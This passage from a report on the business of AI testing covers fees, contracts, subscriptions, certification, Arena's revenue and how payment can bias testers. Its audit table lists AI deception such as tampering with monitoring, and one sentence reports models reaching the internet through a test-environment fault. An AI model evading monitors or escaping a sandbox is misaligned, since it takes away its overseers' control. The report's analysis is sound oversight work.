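If the developer then strengthens its safeguards, it may ask the firm to repeat the attacks. The network and harness already exist, so a retest needs fewer people. In the invented example, two testers for one week would cost $18,000. If the original fee includes the retest, the firm's profit falls from $50,000 to $32,000. A retest billed separately could be the most profitable part of the engagement, which is one reason testing firms want clients to come back.

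### The price of greater confidence

Brundage and colleagues estimate prices for the four levels of their audit scale, called AI Assurance Levels. They describe the estimates as loose, "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
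| 2: Moderate | Several months or more | Also training and testing logs, safety documents and staff in several departments | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Several years | Every model, process and decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, the hardware and, at short notice, the buildings | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

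The hypothetical $450,000 test falls in the middle of the range for limited assurance. At this level the auditor takes most of the developer's statements on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The conclusion applies to one system and gives little information about other models the developer may be using internally.

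An auditor providing moderate assurance also checks whether the developer did what it said it did. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, interviews staff about how they make decisions in practice, and confirms that the model it examined is the one the public uses. These checks can expose carelessness or cherry-picked results. The price roughly doubles or triples because the work takes more people and time, and a wider range of skills.

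The prices for the two highest levels deserve the least confidence, because no auditor could yet provide those services. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could deliver limited assurance immediately and moderate assurance by mid-year, given some investment. They thought high assurance might be possible in early 2027 and very high assurance in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They also give a single price range for the two highest levels, although very high assurance adds several independent audit teams, surprise inspections and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering. At the invented rate of $9,000 a week, $3 million would pay for about six people for a year, which seems few for watching everything a large developer does. The paper notes that automation could reduce the cost, but auditors may spend the savings on more computing as the risks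 grow.

Brundage and colleagues say that someone other than the audited company must pay for a high-assurance audit. A testing firm hoping to move up from limited assurance would have to find a new kind of customer as well as new skills.

Deployers buy much smaller tests. At the same invented rate, two testers who spent two weeks attacking the bank's customer-service agent would cost $36,000, so the firm might charge $45,000. If scoping and contract talks take an extra week of a tester's time on either job, the added $9,000 is 2% of the developer's fee but 20% of the bank's, and it uses up the firm's entire profit on the bank's test. This probably explains why suppliers to deployers like standard packages and software with a monthly price, which need less negotiation per sale.

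### What the tester may keep

The contract also determines what the firm can do with its work afterwards. Most contracts are private, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers.

The excerpts make the terms of the agreement, presumably including the fee, confidential, along with the tester's work and anything the tester learns about OpenAI's business. If other developers require similar clauses, it's hard for a new testing firm to find out what its rivals charge and for a client to tell whether a quote is reasonable.

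Testers may use their work for research, publication or teaching, but only for non-commercial purposes and only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the Israeli firm Irregular that appeared after such a review. In the Future of Life Institute survey, it said testers could publish freely about a model after its release if they tested the public version separately. It also said it had the final say over what appears in its own system cards. Publication shows future clients what a testing firm can do, but a firm that needs approval can't promise investors or its next client that a particular result will become public.

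Ownership matters even more to the firm's costs. The excerpts restrict commercial use of whatever the tester creates or discovers during the engagement, but exempt information the tester already had. A firm can therefore probably reuse a simulated network for another developer if it finished the network before the engagement, but it may need permission if it built the network during the engagement. The excerpts do not define the tester's "work product", and contracts may assign it differently, so a careful firm would list the tests it already owns before signing.

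Reusing the network could raise profit considerably. Suppose the four testers in the invented example spend four of their ten weeks building it, at a cost of $144,000. Reusing it for another developer at the same fee, instead of building a different one, would raise the profit on that engagement from $50,000 to $194,000.

A test can also lose its value if the client keeps a copy and the contents leak into training data. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers could ask it not to retain their questions and the model's answers, but that it couldn't always do this for unreleased models.

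Contracts can also fail to cover what a test produces. In 2026, a fault in Irregular's test environment let some models reach the internet, and lawyers for all sides had to help decide whether the firm could legally share its logs with the developers, as Globes reported in *המודלים השתוללו ואלופי הדיבייט מת"א תפסו כותרות ראשיות בעולם*.

### Irregular's business

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, sells tests of whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks and how well they withstand them. The technology news site The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired it to examine how people might use their models for hacking or fraud, and to recommend ways to prevent it. Irregular also works for Meta and for governments, including Britain's.

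In a typical test, Irregular tells a model to attack a target inside an isolated network and scores how well it does. Sometimes it sets an impossible task and scores the techniques the model tries. The work takes days or weeks, depending on the model and the type of test, according to The Indian Express's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Irregular runs hundreds of evaluations repeatedly on its own platform. Once the platform exists, the main expenses of another run are computing power and review time. A developer would need hundreds of security staff to do the same work by hand, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026). That comparison helps Irregular justify its fees, although a developer could also build its own platform.

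In September 2025 Irregular announced that it had raised $80 million from investors. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* also claims "millions in annual revenue already". The company has given no exact amount, and no newer figure appears to be public. If "millions" means less than $10 million, its annual revenue was equivalent to the fees from at most 22 engagements at the invented price of $450,000 each.

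Irregular has since grown to 50 employees, its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes in September 2026. He said that the large developers were giving it more work and that it now helps to train models to be safer as well as testing them. If each employee costs, say, $200,000 a year, the company would need $10 million a year for staff, before computing costs, so it must either have increased its revenue since 2025 or be spending its investors' money.

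Irregular's investors are evidently paying for expected growth. They valued the company at $450 million in 2025, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, which is more than 45 times its yearly revenue if that was below $10 million. A year later it was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*, though the deal had not yet closed. To justify that valuation with single tests that each earn $50,000 in profit, Irregular would need to sell thousands of them a year, far more than the handful of large developers could buy.

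## How do testing firms turn single tests into recurring revenue?

A test result applies to one version of an AI system, and most customers keep changing their systems. A testing firm can earn repeat income from those changes, but only if customers pay it to test again instead of rerunning the old test themselves.

### Why results go out of date

Suppose a firm attacks the bank's customer-service agent in March, and 2% of the attacks succeed. In April the developer replaces the model behind the agent with a newer one, which may block attacks that used to work but be vulnerable to others. In May the bank rewrites the agent's instructions to make it sound friendlier, and the agent starts granting exceptions it used to refuse. In June the bank lets the agent issue refunds, so a successful attack can now cost money as well as leak information. In July the bank loosens a filter that had been blocking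 genuine customers. By August nobody knows whether the 2% figure still holds.

These changes require different work. After a change of model, the bank can use software to rerun the March attacks cheaply and compare the results. The refund tool needs new attacks, because nobody tried to obtain a refund in March. If the bank only repeats the old attacks, it may see the same 2% success rate and miss the most expensive fault. A testing firm can probably charge more for devising new attacks than for repeating old ones. Even if the bank changes nothing, attackers keep inventing techniques that the March test did not include.

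A comparison also needs enough attempts. If 10 of 500 attacks succeed in March and 20 of 500 succeed in April, the rate has doubled, but chance could plausibly explain the difference. If 40 of 2,000 succeed in March and 80 of 2,000 in April, chance is a very unlikely explanation, assuming the attacks are independent of each other. A customer that wants to detect small changes after every update therefore needs many test requests.

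ASAPP, which sells AI agents for customer service, tests its systems continuously with software from Promptfoo. The software looks for more than 50 types of vulnerability, and ASAPP records the share of attacks that succeed against each model update, according to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*. Some attacks use prompt injection, while others try to pull one customer's data into another's conversation or push the agent into legal commitments it has no authority to make. Automated graders mark the results.

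ASAPP wants these figures partly for its own customers, whose security chiefs must report to their boards. But ASAPP appears to run the tests and report the results itself, so a bank that wants independent evidence about ASAPP's agent would still need an outside tester. Continuous testing can therefore provide steady income for a software supplier but none for a firm that sells independent assessments.

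### What a renewing customer is worth

In an invented example, a firm charges $60,000 for a yearly contract, and 20% of its customers leave each year. A new customer pays $60,000 in the first year. There is an 80% chance that it pays again in the second year, a 64% chance in the third, and so on. The expected revenue from that customer is:

$60,000 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = $60,000 ÷ 0.2 = $300,000

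A customer that buys one test for $60,000 and never returns brings in only that amount. If contract customers each pay $60,000 a year and half of them leave each year, the expected revenue from each is $60,000 ÷ 0.5, or $120,000.

| Invented example | Expected revenue in the first five years | Expected revenue in total |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, 20% leave each year | $202,000 | $300,000 |
| Contract, 50% leave each year | $116,000 | $120,000 |
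| Single test | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Nearly a third of the $300,000 comes in after the fifth year, and revenue that far off is hard to count on in such a young industry. The comparison also slightly overstates the advantage of contracts, since some customers who buy a single test will buy another without a contract.

Losing customers hurts profit even more than revenue. Suppose a tester needs four weeks to build and run the first test, and another week for each of three quarterly retests. At the $9,000 a week from the earlier example, the first year costs $63,000, and the firm loses $3,000. In later years the tests already exist, so four retests cost $36,000 and the firm keeps $24,000. If 20% of customers leave each year, the expected profit per customer is $93,000. If half leave, it is $21,000. These figures leave out computing and the cost of finding customers, and they assume that the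 customer adds nothing that needs new attacks. A firm that does every retest by hand therefore earns little if customers leave early or the work takes longer than planned, which explains much of the appeal of software.

### Subscriptions

A subscription gives the customer access for a fixed period. Enkrypt AI lists its security platform on Amazon's marketplace for business software at $25,000 for 12 months, with unlimited users. Customers pay extra if they exceed their allowance, and they get no refund unless the law requires one. Subscriptions make the customer's bill predictable and let the firm know most of its income for the year.

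Published prices vary widely. Confident AI charges $200 a month for a plan limited to five projects and $2,000 a month for one with unlimited projects. Braintrust, whose software records and scores the behaviour of AI applications, charges $249 a month, or about $3,000 a year, for its Pro plan. It lists an enterprise licence on Amazon's marketplace at $250,000 a year, more than 80 times as much. Buyers can also ask for a private price, so the list price may be only a starting point for negotiation.

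Much of the price difference pays for administrative features. Braintrust's enterprise customers can run the software on their own systems, set their own data retention rules, and get guaranteed availability. They can also sign the agreement that American law requires when a supplier handles patients' health records. A hospital needs that agreement even if a cheaper plan's tests are good enough.

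An engineer who runs one scan before a launch and never logs in again will have trouble justifying a subscription renewal. Software that runs automatically avoids this problem. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Promptfoo's customers can save a set of tests, run it before every release, and block the release if the product fails. A team that does this has to replace part of its release process before it can cancel.

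### Fees per test request

A flat subscription can lose money on a customer that tests heavily, because every attack uses computing power. Promptfoo deals with this by counting probes, or single test requests. Its free version includes 10,000 red-teaming probes a month, a limit Promptfoo attributes to the cost of using language models to write some of the attacks and grade the replies. Enterprise customers can buy more probes at prices quoted to each customer.

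A small customer can do a lot of testing within the free allowance. Suppose one scan uses 500 probes. A team that scans one application every week would use a little over 2,000 probes a month. Sacra gives the example of a company that scans 50 applications every week. At 500 probes each, that company would use 25,000 probes a week and exhaust its free allowance within days. Long attacks also use more of the allowance. If an attack on the bank's agent takes ten messages, it presumably counts as ten probes.

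Promptfoo's free product includes open-source software that engineers can run on their own computers. Sacra considers this free version the company's main way of finding customers. Engineers install it without asking permission, and their employer starts paying when several teams need shared results, access controls or continuous monitoring. Promptfoo spends little on persuading these customers because they already know the product. But many users will never need the paid features, and an employer with capable engineers may build its own versions of them.

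Other firms charge by larger units. A contract for AIProtectt, a product of the security firm Protectt.ai, includes two scans of AI agents a month. Beyond those, the customer pays for each type of attack it runs, such as jailbreaks or attempts to extract personal data.

Charging by usage protects the supplier's margin but gives the customer a reason to test less. If jailbreaks failed last month, the customer can save money by skipping those tests this month, even though a new model may be vulnerable. A larger free allowance or a fixed price for each update would weaken this incentive but reduce the supplier's margin.

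### Fees per volume of evaluation data

Another approach is to charge for the records that testing produces. Braintrust charges by the gigabyte for processed data, mainly records of each step an application took to produce an answer. It also charges for each recorded score, the mark that a program or a language model gives to an answer. The Pro plan includes 5 gigabytes and 50,000 scores a month. Additional usage costs $3 per gigabyte and $1.50 per 1,000 scores.

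Suppose the bank's agent handles 400,000 conversations a month, and each creates 100 kilobytes of records, or 40 gigabytes in total. The bank gives 100,000 of those conversations two scores each, for accuracy and politeness. It would pay the $249 subscription, $105 for the extra data and $225 for the extra scores, which comes to $579 a month, or about $7,000 a year. In the earlier example, the bank paid $45,000 for two testers to attack the same agent for two weeks.

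Many applications produce too little data to earn a testing firm any revenue. One example in Braintrust's price calculator uses 65 million tokens a month and scores 15% of the activity. That produces less than a gigabyte of data and about 3,700 scores, well within the free plan.

With this method, the supplier's income grows as the customer's product becomes popular, without another sale. But traffic is a poor measure of how much testing a system needs. An agent that moves large sums for a few wealthy clients might produce far less billable data than a chatbot that recommends films. Customers can also lower the bill by scoring fewer conversations or deleting records sooner. Braintrust's Pro plan keeps data for 30 days and charges $0.50 per gigabyte for each additional month. If the bank deletes its records to save money and later discovers a leak, it may not be able to tell when the leak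 began.

### Periodic audits and certificates

A certificate expires on a known date, so the issuing firm can sell a renewal without having to argue that the customer's system has changed. How often the certificate must be renewed depends on what it covers.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance start-up. The certificate lasts 12 months, but the agent must undergo technical testing at least every three months to keep it, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which sells an AI customer-service agent. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so a company that passed last year may have to meet new requirements to renew.

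A company first decides which agents to certify. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says companies with several agents typically begin with those that have the most freedom to act, handle the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. AIUC's staff compare the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and help it fill the gaps. AIUC then attacks the agent to look for faults such as invented answers, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

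Several firms compete for the auditing work. Schellman stresses that it only assesses and does not advise. BSI, the British standards organisation, audits a company's governance, policies and processes. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review the agent's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it can be certified. The whole process takes roughly four to ten weeks.

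ISO/IEC 42001 covers management, so a change of model doesn't necessarily affect the certificate. In the first stage of the certification audit, which usually lasts one or two days, an auditor reads documents and meets the people responsible. In the second stage, typically 4 to 12 weeks later, the auditor tests whether the procedures work in practice. If more than six months pass between the stages, the organisation may have to repeat the first, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

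Once certified to ISO 42001, an organisation needs regular "surveillance" audits and a new certification after three years, according to *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System* by ERM CVS, itself a certification body. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a set of personal notes on the standard by shashankvaidya99 (2026), puts the surveillance audits at about 12 and 24 months. The first surveillance audit covers roughly a third of the management system, whereas recertification covers all of it.

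| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Particular AI agents and the controls around them | An organisation's management of AI |
| Work before the first certificate | Gap review, repairs, attacks on the agent, audit | Review of documents, then audit of practice |
| Who does it | AIUC runs the tests; an accredited auditor makes the assessment | A certification body |
| Certificate lasts | 12 months | Three years |
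| Work in between | Tests at least every three months | Surveillance audits, at about 12 and 24 months |

Certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 can seek accreditation from national bodies. BSI (2026) announced that it had become the first to hold American, British and Dutch accreditation. According to the standards distributor iTeh, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers how a certification body should calculate the length of an audit and when it should suspend or withdraw a certificate. The rules on length presumably make it harder to win customers with a very short, cheap audit, which helps protect the fees of certification bodies that do the work properly.

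Over three years, a company with an AIUC-1 certificate needs three audits and about a dozen rounds of testing. ISO/IEC 42001 creates much less technical work. But a rival testing firm may gain little from either, because AIUC red-teams the agents itself and ISO/IEC 42001 audits examine how a company manages AI. If a bank gave its agent access to refunds the day after a quarterly test, that change could also go untested for nearly three months.

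Certificates probably retain customers better than software does, because outsiders can see when one lapses. Suppliers that need a certificate to win a bank's business will renew it even in a year when their own engineers learn nothing from the audit. They lose that reason to renew if the bank stops asking for certificates.

### Arena's $100 million run rate

Recurring revenue is income that customers have contracted to repeat. Run rate is revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. If a firm sells one $60,000 test in December and has no other customers, its run rate based on that month is $720,000 and its recurring revenue is zero. Arena has published the largest figures of any company devoted to evaluation, and they are run rates.

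Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. That September, then called LMArena, it launched a paid service called AI Evaluations. Customers receive a detailed analysis of how users judged their model, a sample of the feedback to check the analysis against, and a promised delivery time. Open-weight models (which anyone can download) and non-profits qualify for flexible prices. The company promised to rank customers and non-customers by the same method, but critics dispute its neutrality.

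| Date | Company's revenue figure | Private valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Paid service launched | – |
| December 2025 | Run rate above $30 million | – |
| January 2026 | – | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | Run rate above $100 million | – |
| October 2026 | "Annualized revenue" above $100 million | $3.1 billion |

LMArena (2026) called the December figure an "annualized consumption run rate" when it announced that it had raised $150 million. The Information reported that the money would help pay for the computing power to run models for customers such as OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. Arena therefore has a large expense that grows with its sales, so its profit is hard to infer from its revenue.

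In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's co-founder and chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote that the June milestone showed the company had built a "durable" business. But he also told TechCrunch that customers pay for what they consume, so the revenue isn't recurring in the usual sense, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Revenue depends on how many comparisons, votes and prompts customers buy, according to Sacra, which infers from Arena's rapid growth that a few large customers provided most of the early revenue.

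A run rate of $100 million means Arena was earning about $8.3 million a month. Suppose its monthly revenue rose steadily from nothing in September to $2.5 million in December, then to $8.3 million in June. It would have earned about $36 million in those nine months, a little over a third of the run rate. If five customers each provided a fifth of the revenue, losing one would cut the run rate by $20 million.

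Arena's customers have good reasons to return. Large developers release models often, and votes on an old model are weak evidence about a new one. Arena has also added tests of agents. But developers may buy most of their evaluations just before a launch, in which case annualising a busy month's revenue would overstate the year's total. Arena raised another $200 million in October and again put its annualised revenue at more than $100 million, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Because it gave the same round figure in June, it is unclear whether sales had grown since then.

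Even if the revenue lasts, much of it may come from developers who want to improve their models rather than from demand for independent checks. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies such as Mercor and Surge, which supply human judgements that developers use to refine their models. A developer that buys votes from Arena for this purpose doesn't need to convince anyone that its model is safe. Developers spend heavily on such work. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web.

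A smaller company, Design Arena, sells similar data. Sacra's *Design Arena B2B Data Model* estimates the company's annualised revenue at $60 million, with about ten staff. Users compare designs for free, and a few large developers pay for private evaluations and data on users' preferences. Sacra finds no meaningful subscription business there either. The fastest-growing sales in evaluation seem to come from customers who buy repeatedly without long-term contracts.

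### Slow sales of evaluation software

Companies that sell evaluation software to deployers had a much slower start. In spring 2025, The Information published previously undisclosed sales figures from several start-ups and found that corporate customers had been slow to buy. Its clearest example was Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI engineers. It had $50 million in annual recurring revenue in December 2024, but only 2%, or about $1 million, came from Weave, the evaluation product it had begun selling about a year before.

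The finding is out of date because companies have since put many more AI agents into use. No later revenue figures appear to be public for Weave, or for Braintrust and Patronus, which The Information also named. Braintrust's price list hints at how revenue could have changed. Four customers paying the full $250,000 for its enterprise licence would match Weave's entire revenue at the end of 2024, but the list doesn't show how many customers pay that price.

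The contrast with Arena is partly due to what each company sells. A developer can't easily assemble millions of people to compare its unreleased model with a rival's, whereas a deployer's engineers can write test questions, starting with free software such as Promptfoo's. Paid software has to save them enough time to justify the subscription, which is harder to show when the deployer's product has not yet failed in public.

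### Selling the remedy as well

Runtime protection, which is software that blocks hostile messages, gives testing firms steadier income than tests do. A bank can put off a test for a month without noticing any difference, but if it turns off the protection, the next attack may get through. The software also checks every message, so its use grows with traffic.

Combining the two products has technical advantages. When Promptfoo's tests find a weakness, its enterprise software can turn the finding into a rule that blocks similar inputs, outputs or uses of tools, according to Sacra. This gives the bank a temporary defence while its engineers repair the agent. Enkrypt AI exaggerates in its sales material when it calls red teaming "ineffective without the ability to eliminate the threats it identifies", since the bank could repair the fault itself or buy protection elsewhere. But a busy security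 team may well prefer to deal with one supplier. Gray Swan and Alice, another security firm, also sell both kinds of product.

A testing firm's conflict of interest changes once the customer has bought its protection. Before the sale, the firm benefits from finding many alarming faults, because each one helps sell the protection. Afterwards it benefits from finding few, because a new fault suggests that the protection doesn't work. The firm chooses which attacks to run and how to grade them, so it can get a convenient result without falsifying anything.

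Suppose a firm runs 1,000 attacks on the bank's agent and 40 succeed. It builds a filter from those 40, sells it to the bank and repeats the same 1,000 attacks, and only 2 succeed. The firm can truthfully report a 95% reduction. Another tester then writes 1,000 new attacks of similar difficulty, and 30 succeed, so the filter has stopped only about a quarter of the new attacks that would otherwise have worked. The first retest mostly showed that the filter recognised attacks its makers had already seen.

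The bank can reduce this problem by having a different firm do the retest, or by requiring a set of attacks that the filter's makers never see. As another safeguard, Schellman refuses to advise the companies it assesses, although AIUC helps a company prepare for the certificate and then runs the technical tests. A bank that only wants fewer successful attacks may accept these conflicts to get faster repairs.

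## Who pays the tester, and does it change the findings?

In most commercial AI testing, the company being tested chooses the tester and pays the fee. This gives the tester a reason to be lenient, even if it doesn't also sell filters and nobody asks it for a favour. Researchers have measured how much such payments affect findings in other industries, but there is very little research on the effect in AI.

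### Why a fixed fee doesn't remove the pressure

OpenAI says that its payments to outside assessors never depend on the results. That rule removes the most direct incentive to soften findings, but a tester with a fixed fee can still lose a lot of money if a harsh finding leads the developer to go elsewhere for its next test. Suppose a firm tests a developer's model for $450,000 and concludes that it could help criminals break into company networks. The firm receives its fee, and the developer has to delay its launch. When the developer needs a test of its next model a few months later, it can hire the same firm, try a rival known for milder findings, or do the work itself.

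Testers can see which firms developers invite back, so developers can influence them without making threats. Testers also need access to future models, which developers grant voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues think this may put implicit pressure on testers to avoid findings that could end the relationship. Testers who work for free have the same worry about losing access.

Developers can get favourable reports even when every tester is honest. Some firms may need stronger evidence than others before they call a model dangerous. If developers keep rehiring the firms that need the most evidence, those firms will end up with most of the work.

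A tester that bends its findings can usually do so without falsifying a number. It can agree to leave a risk out of the contract, stop at a lower token limit, or describe a borderline result as "limited evidence". Each choice is defensible, and readers of the report may never learn that the tester had other options. Even after an honest test, the client can keep the report private, as some New York employers did with audits of their hiring tools.

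### What a reputation is worth

Testing firms can reply that flattery would be bad for business. People want an outside report because they don't trust the company's own account, so a report from a firm known for pleasing its clients would have little value. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* applies this argument to individuals. The firm uses named experts who have spent decades building public reputations, and argues that this makes it harder for them to compromise quietly.

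The argument about lost business and the argument about reputation fit into one condition. Honesty pays a testing firm when:

chance of exposure × value of reputation > business lost through honesty

The chance of exposure is the probability that outsiders discover the firm softened its report. The value of the firm's reputation is the profit it would lose if they did. The business lost is the profit the firm can expect to lose from the client after a harsh report.

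In an invented example, a developer would normally buy eight more tests from a firm. Because the firm can reuse its simulated network, it would make a profit of about $190,000 on each test, or roughly $1.5 million in total. If a harsh report has a 40% chance of ending the relationship, the firm's expected loss is $600,000. Its reputation is worth $10 million.

| Invented example | 5% chance of exposure | 10% chance of exposure |
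|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of reputation from a softened report | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected loss of business from an honest report | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| More profitable choice | Softening, by $100,000 | Honesty, by $400,000 |

The two choices are equally profitable at 6%. Many testers would report honestly even at a loss, and few would do this calculation before writing. The condition describes the strength and direction of a firm's financial incentive.

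In most AI tests, a tester who plays down a fault probably has a low chance of being exposed. Somebody has to discover the fault, and outsiders then have to work out that the tester knew about it. If the first has a 25% chance and the second then has a 20% chance, the chance of exposure is 5%. Confidential reports make the second step harder. An honest red team can also miss an attack that a more patient one would find, so a dishonest team can claim that it missed the fault.

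New firms have less reputation to lose. If the firm in the example had a reputation worth $2 million, honesty would be more profitable than dishonesty only if the chance of exposure were above 30%.

A reputation for honesty also has to matter to whoever hires the tester. A chatbot company that needs to convince a sceptical bank will look for a tester the bank trusts. A company that only needs a document to satisfy a rule may prefer a tester known to be lenient. Legal mandates could therefore make the problem worse. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large developers to have annual independent audits of their catastrophic-risk assessments from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Such a mandate stops a developer from giving up audits after a bad result, but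 if the developer still picks the auditor, it can replace a strict one.

### Evidence from factories

The best evidence on whether payment changes findings comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial with the state's environmental regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

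The trial covered 473 factories. About half kept the usual arrangement, in which the factory chose and paid its auditor. The rest were randomly assigned an auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated a random sample of these auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

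Under the new arrangement, random assignment meant that an auditor lost little or no business by being strict, and the repeated readings made false reports more likely to be caught. But because the researchers introduced these changes together, the trial can't show how much payment from a pool would achieve without the repeated readings.

AI testing shares the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat, because the client chooses and pays the tester. Cheating may be harder to detect in AI testing than it was in Gujarat, since an AI test is often hard to repeat, whereas an engineer can return to a chimney and measure it again.

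Gujarat's factories, however, bought audits because the law required them, and had little use for an auditor's good reputation. A developer that quotes METR in a system card wants METR's credibility. The trial is probably a poor guide to how well-known AI testers behave today, but a better one to what could happen if a law created demand for thousands of cheap AI audits.

### Evidence from bond ratings

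Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. They used to make their money by selling ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by Xuefeng Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, uses this four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of about 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P's ratings were lower on average. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase was in bonds with high expected fees or weak credit quality, where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

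Unlike the Gujarat team, the researchers could not assign payment at random. But Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a change in the economy probably doesn't explain the result. The study is also more relevant to leading AI testers than the Gujarat trial, because it concerns two large firms with valuable reputations.

Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that failed to get a top rating for a package of mortgages from one agency would go to another. Issuers had been paying for ratings for more than thirty years by then, so payment alone doesn't explain why the ratings failed when they did. One important difference was that a few banks put together most of the mortgage packages, so an agency would lose far more business by upsetting one of them than by upsetting an ordinary company. AI testers that work for developers also have very few customers.

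Adding more testers may not make findings more reliable. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as a third rating agency, Fitch, gained business, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default. Brundage and colleagues want a larger and more varied pool of AI auditors. This would bring in more skills, but it would also give a developer more alternatives to a strict auditor, unless someone else chooses the auditor.

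Investors could eventually compare each bond's rating with whether the company repaid. AI testers have no common scale, and a model that a tester wrongly called safe may cause no visible harm for years. A similar study of AI testing would therefore be difficult, and a lenient AI tester is better protected than a lenient rating agency.

### Arena and the developers it ranks

In April 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of Arena's public ranking. They found that a few large developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site without publishing the scores, which let them choose the best performer and leave the others undisclosed. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

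The advantage comes partly from luck. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions, and the limited number of votes gives each score a typical random error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 20 points above the versions' true level, while the score of a single submitted version would on average match its true level.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about 20% of the data from Arena's comparisons, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A developer can use this data to train its next model to please Arena's visitors. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models appear in the ranking, so they had a stake in the argument too.

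Arena replied that every developer could test unreleased models, and that it was not unfair to those that chose to submit fewer. It disputed some of the study's figures and its simulation of the advantage. It also argued that a released model keeps collecting new votes, so any boost to its score from luck soon disappears.

Correcting for luck with new votes addresses only part of the criticism, because the 27 versions may also differ in how much they appeal to Arena's visitors. If they do, the developer can still release the most appealing one, after far more attempts than a smaller rival could make. Meta's case was also unusual because the model that ranked second on Arena was an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. Arena said it had expected Meta to interpret its policy differently, and it changed its rules.

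*The Leaderboard Illusion* doesn't show that money changed a ranking. Its data ends in April 2025, five months before Arena launched its paid service. At that time Arena relied on the large developers mainly for access to their models, which suggests that a tester can become dependent on developers before they pay it. Arena now also depends on them for revenue, so a new study of its neutrality would be more informative than the old one.

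*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses language models to simulate a market in which the evaluator is a company with its own budget and collects fees from the developers it tests. The researchers compared this market with an ordinary one in two pairs of runs, and the results didn't match the shift in market share they had predicted. Two pairs are too few to support a conclusion either way.

### Zico Kolter's two roles

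A tester can also be tied to a developer through a person. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Gray Swan and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. He also chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release. OpenAI has used Gray Swan's contest platform to test its models.

Kolter's roles create a conflict of interest for both organisations. Gray Swan has a reason to be lenient with a company that its co-founder helps to oversee, and the committee may put too much trust in safeguards that Gray Swan has tested. Rival developers could also hesitate to show Gray Swan an unreleased model. But few people know as much as Kolter about how safeguards fail, and OpenAI's management would find it easier to reassure a committee without such experts. No public evidence suggests that the two roles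 have changed a finding.

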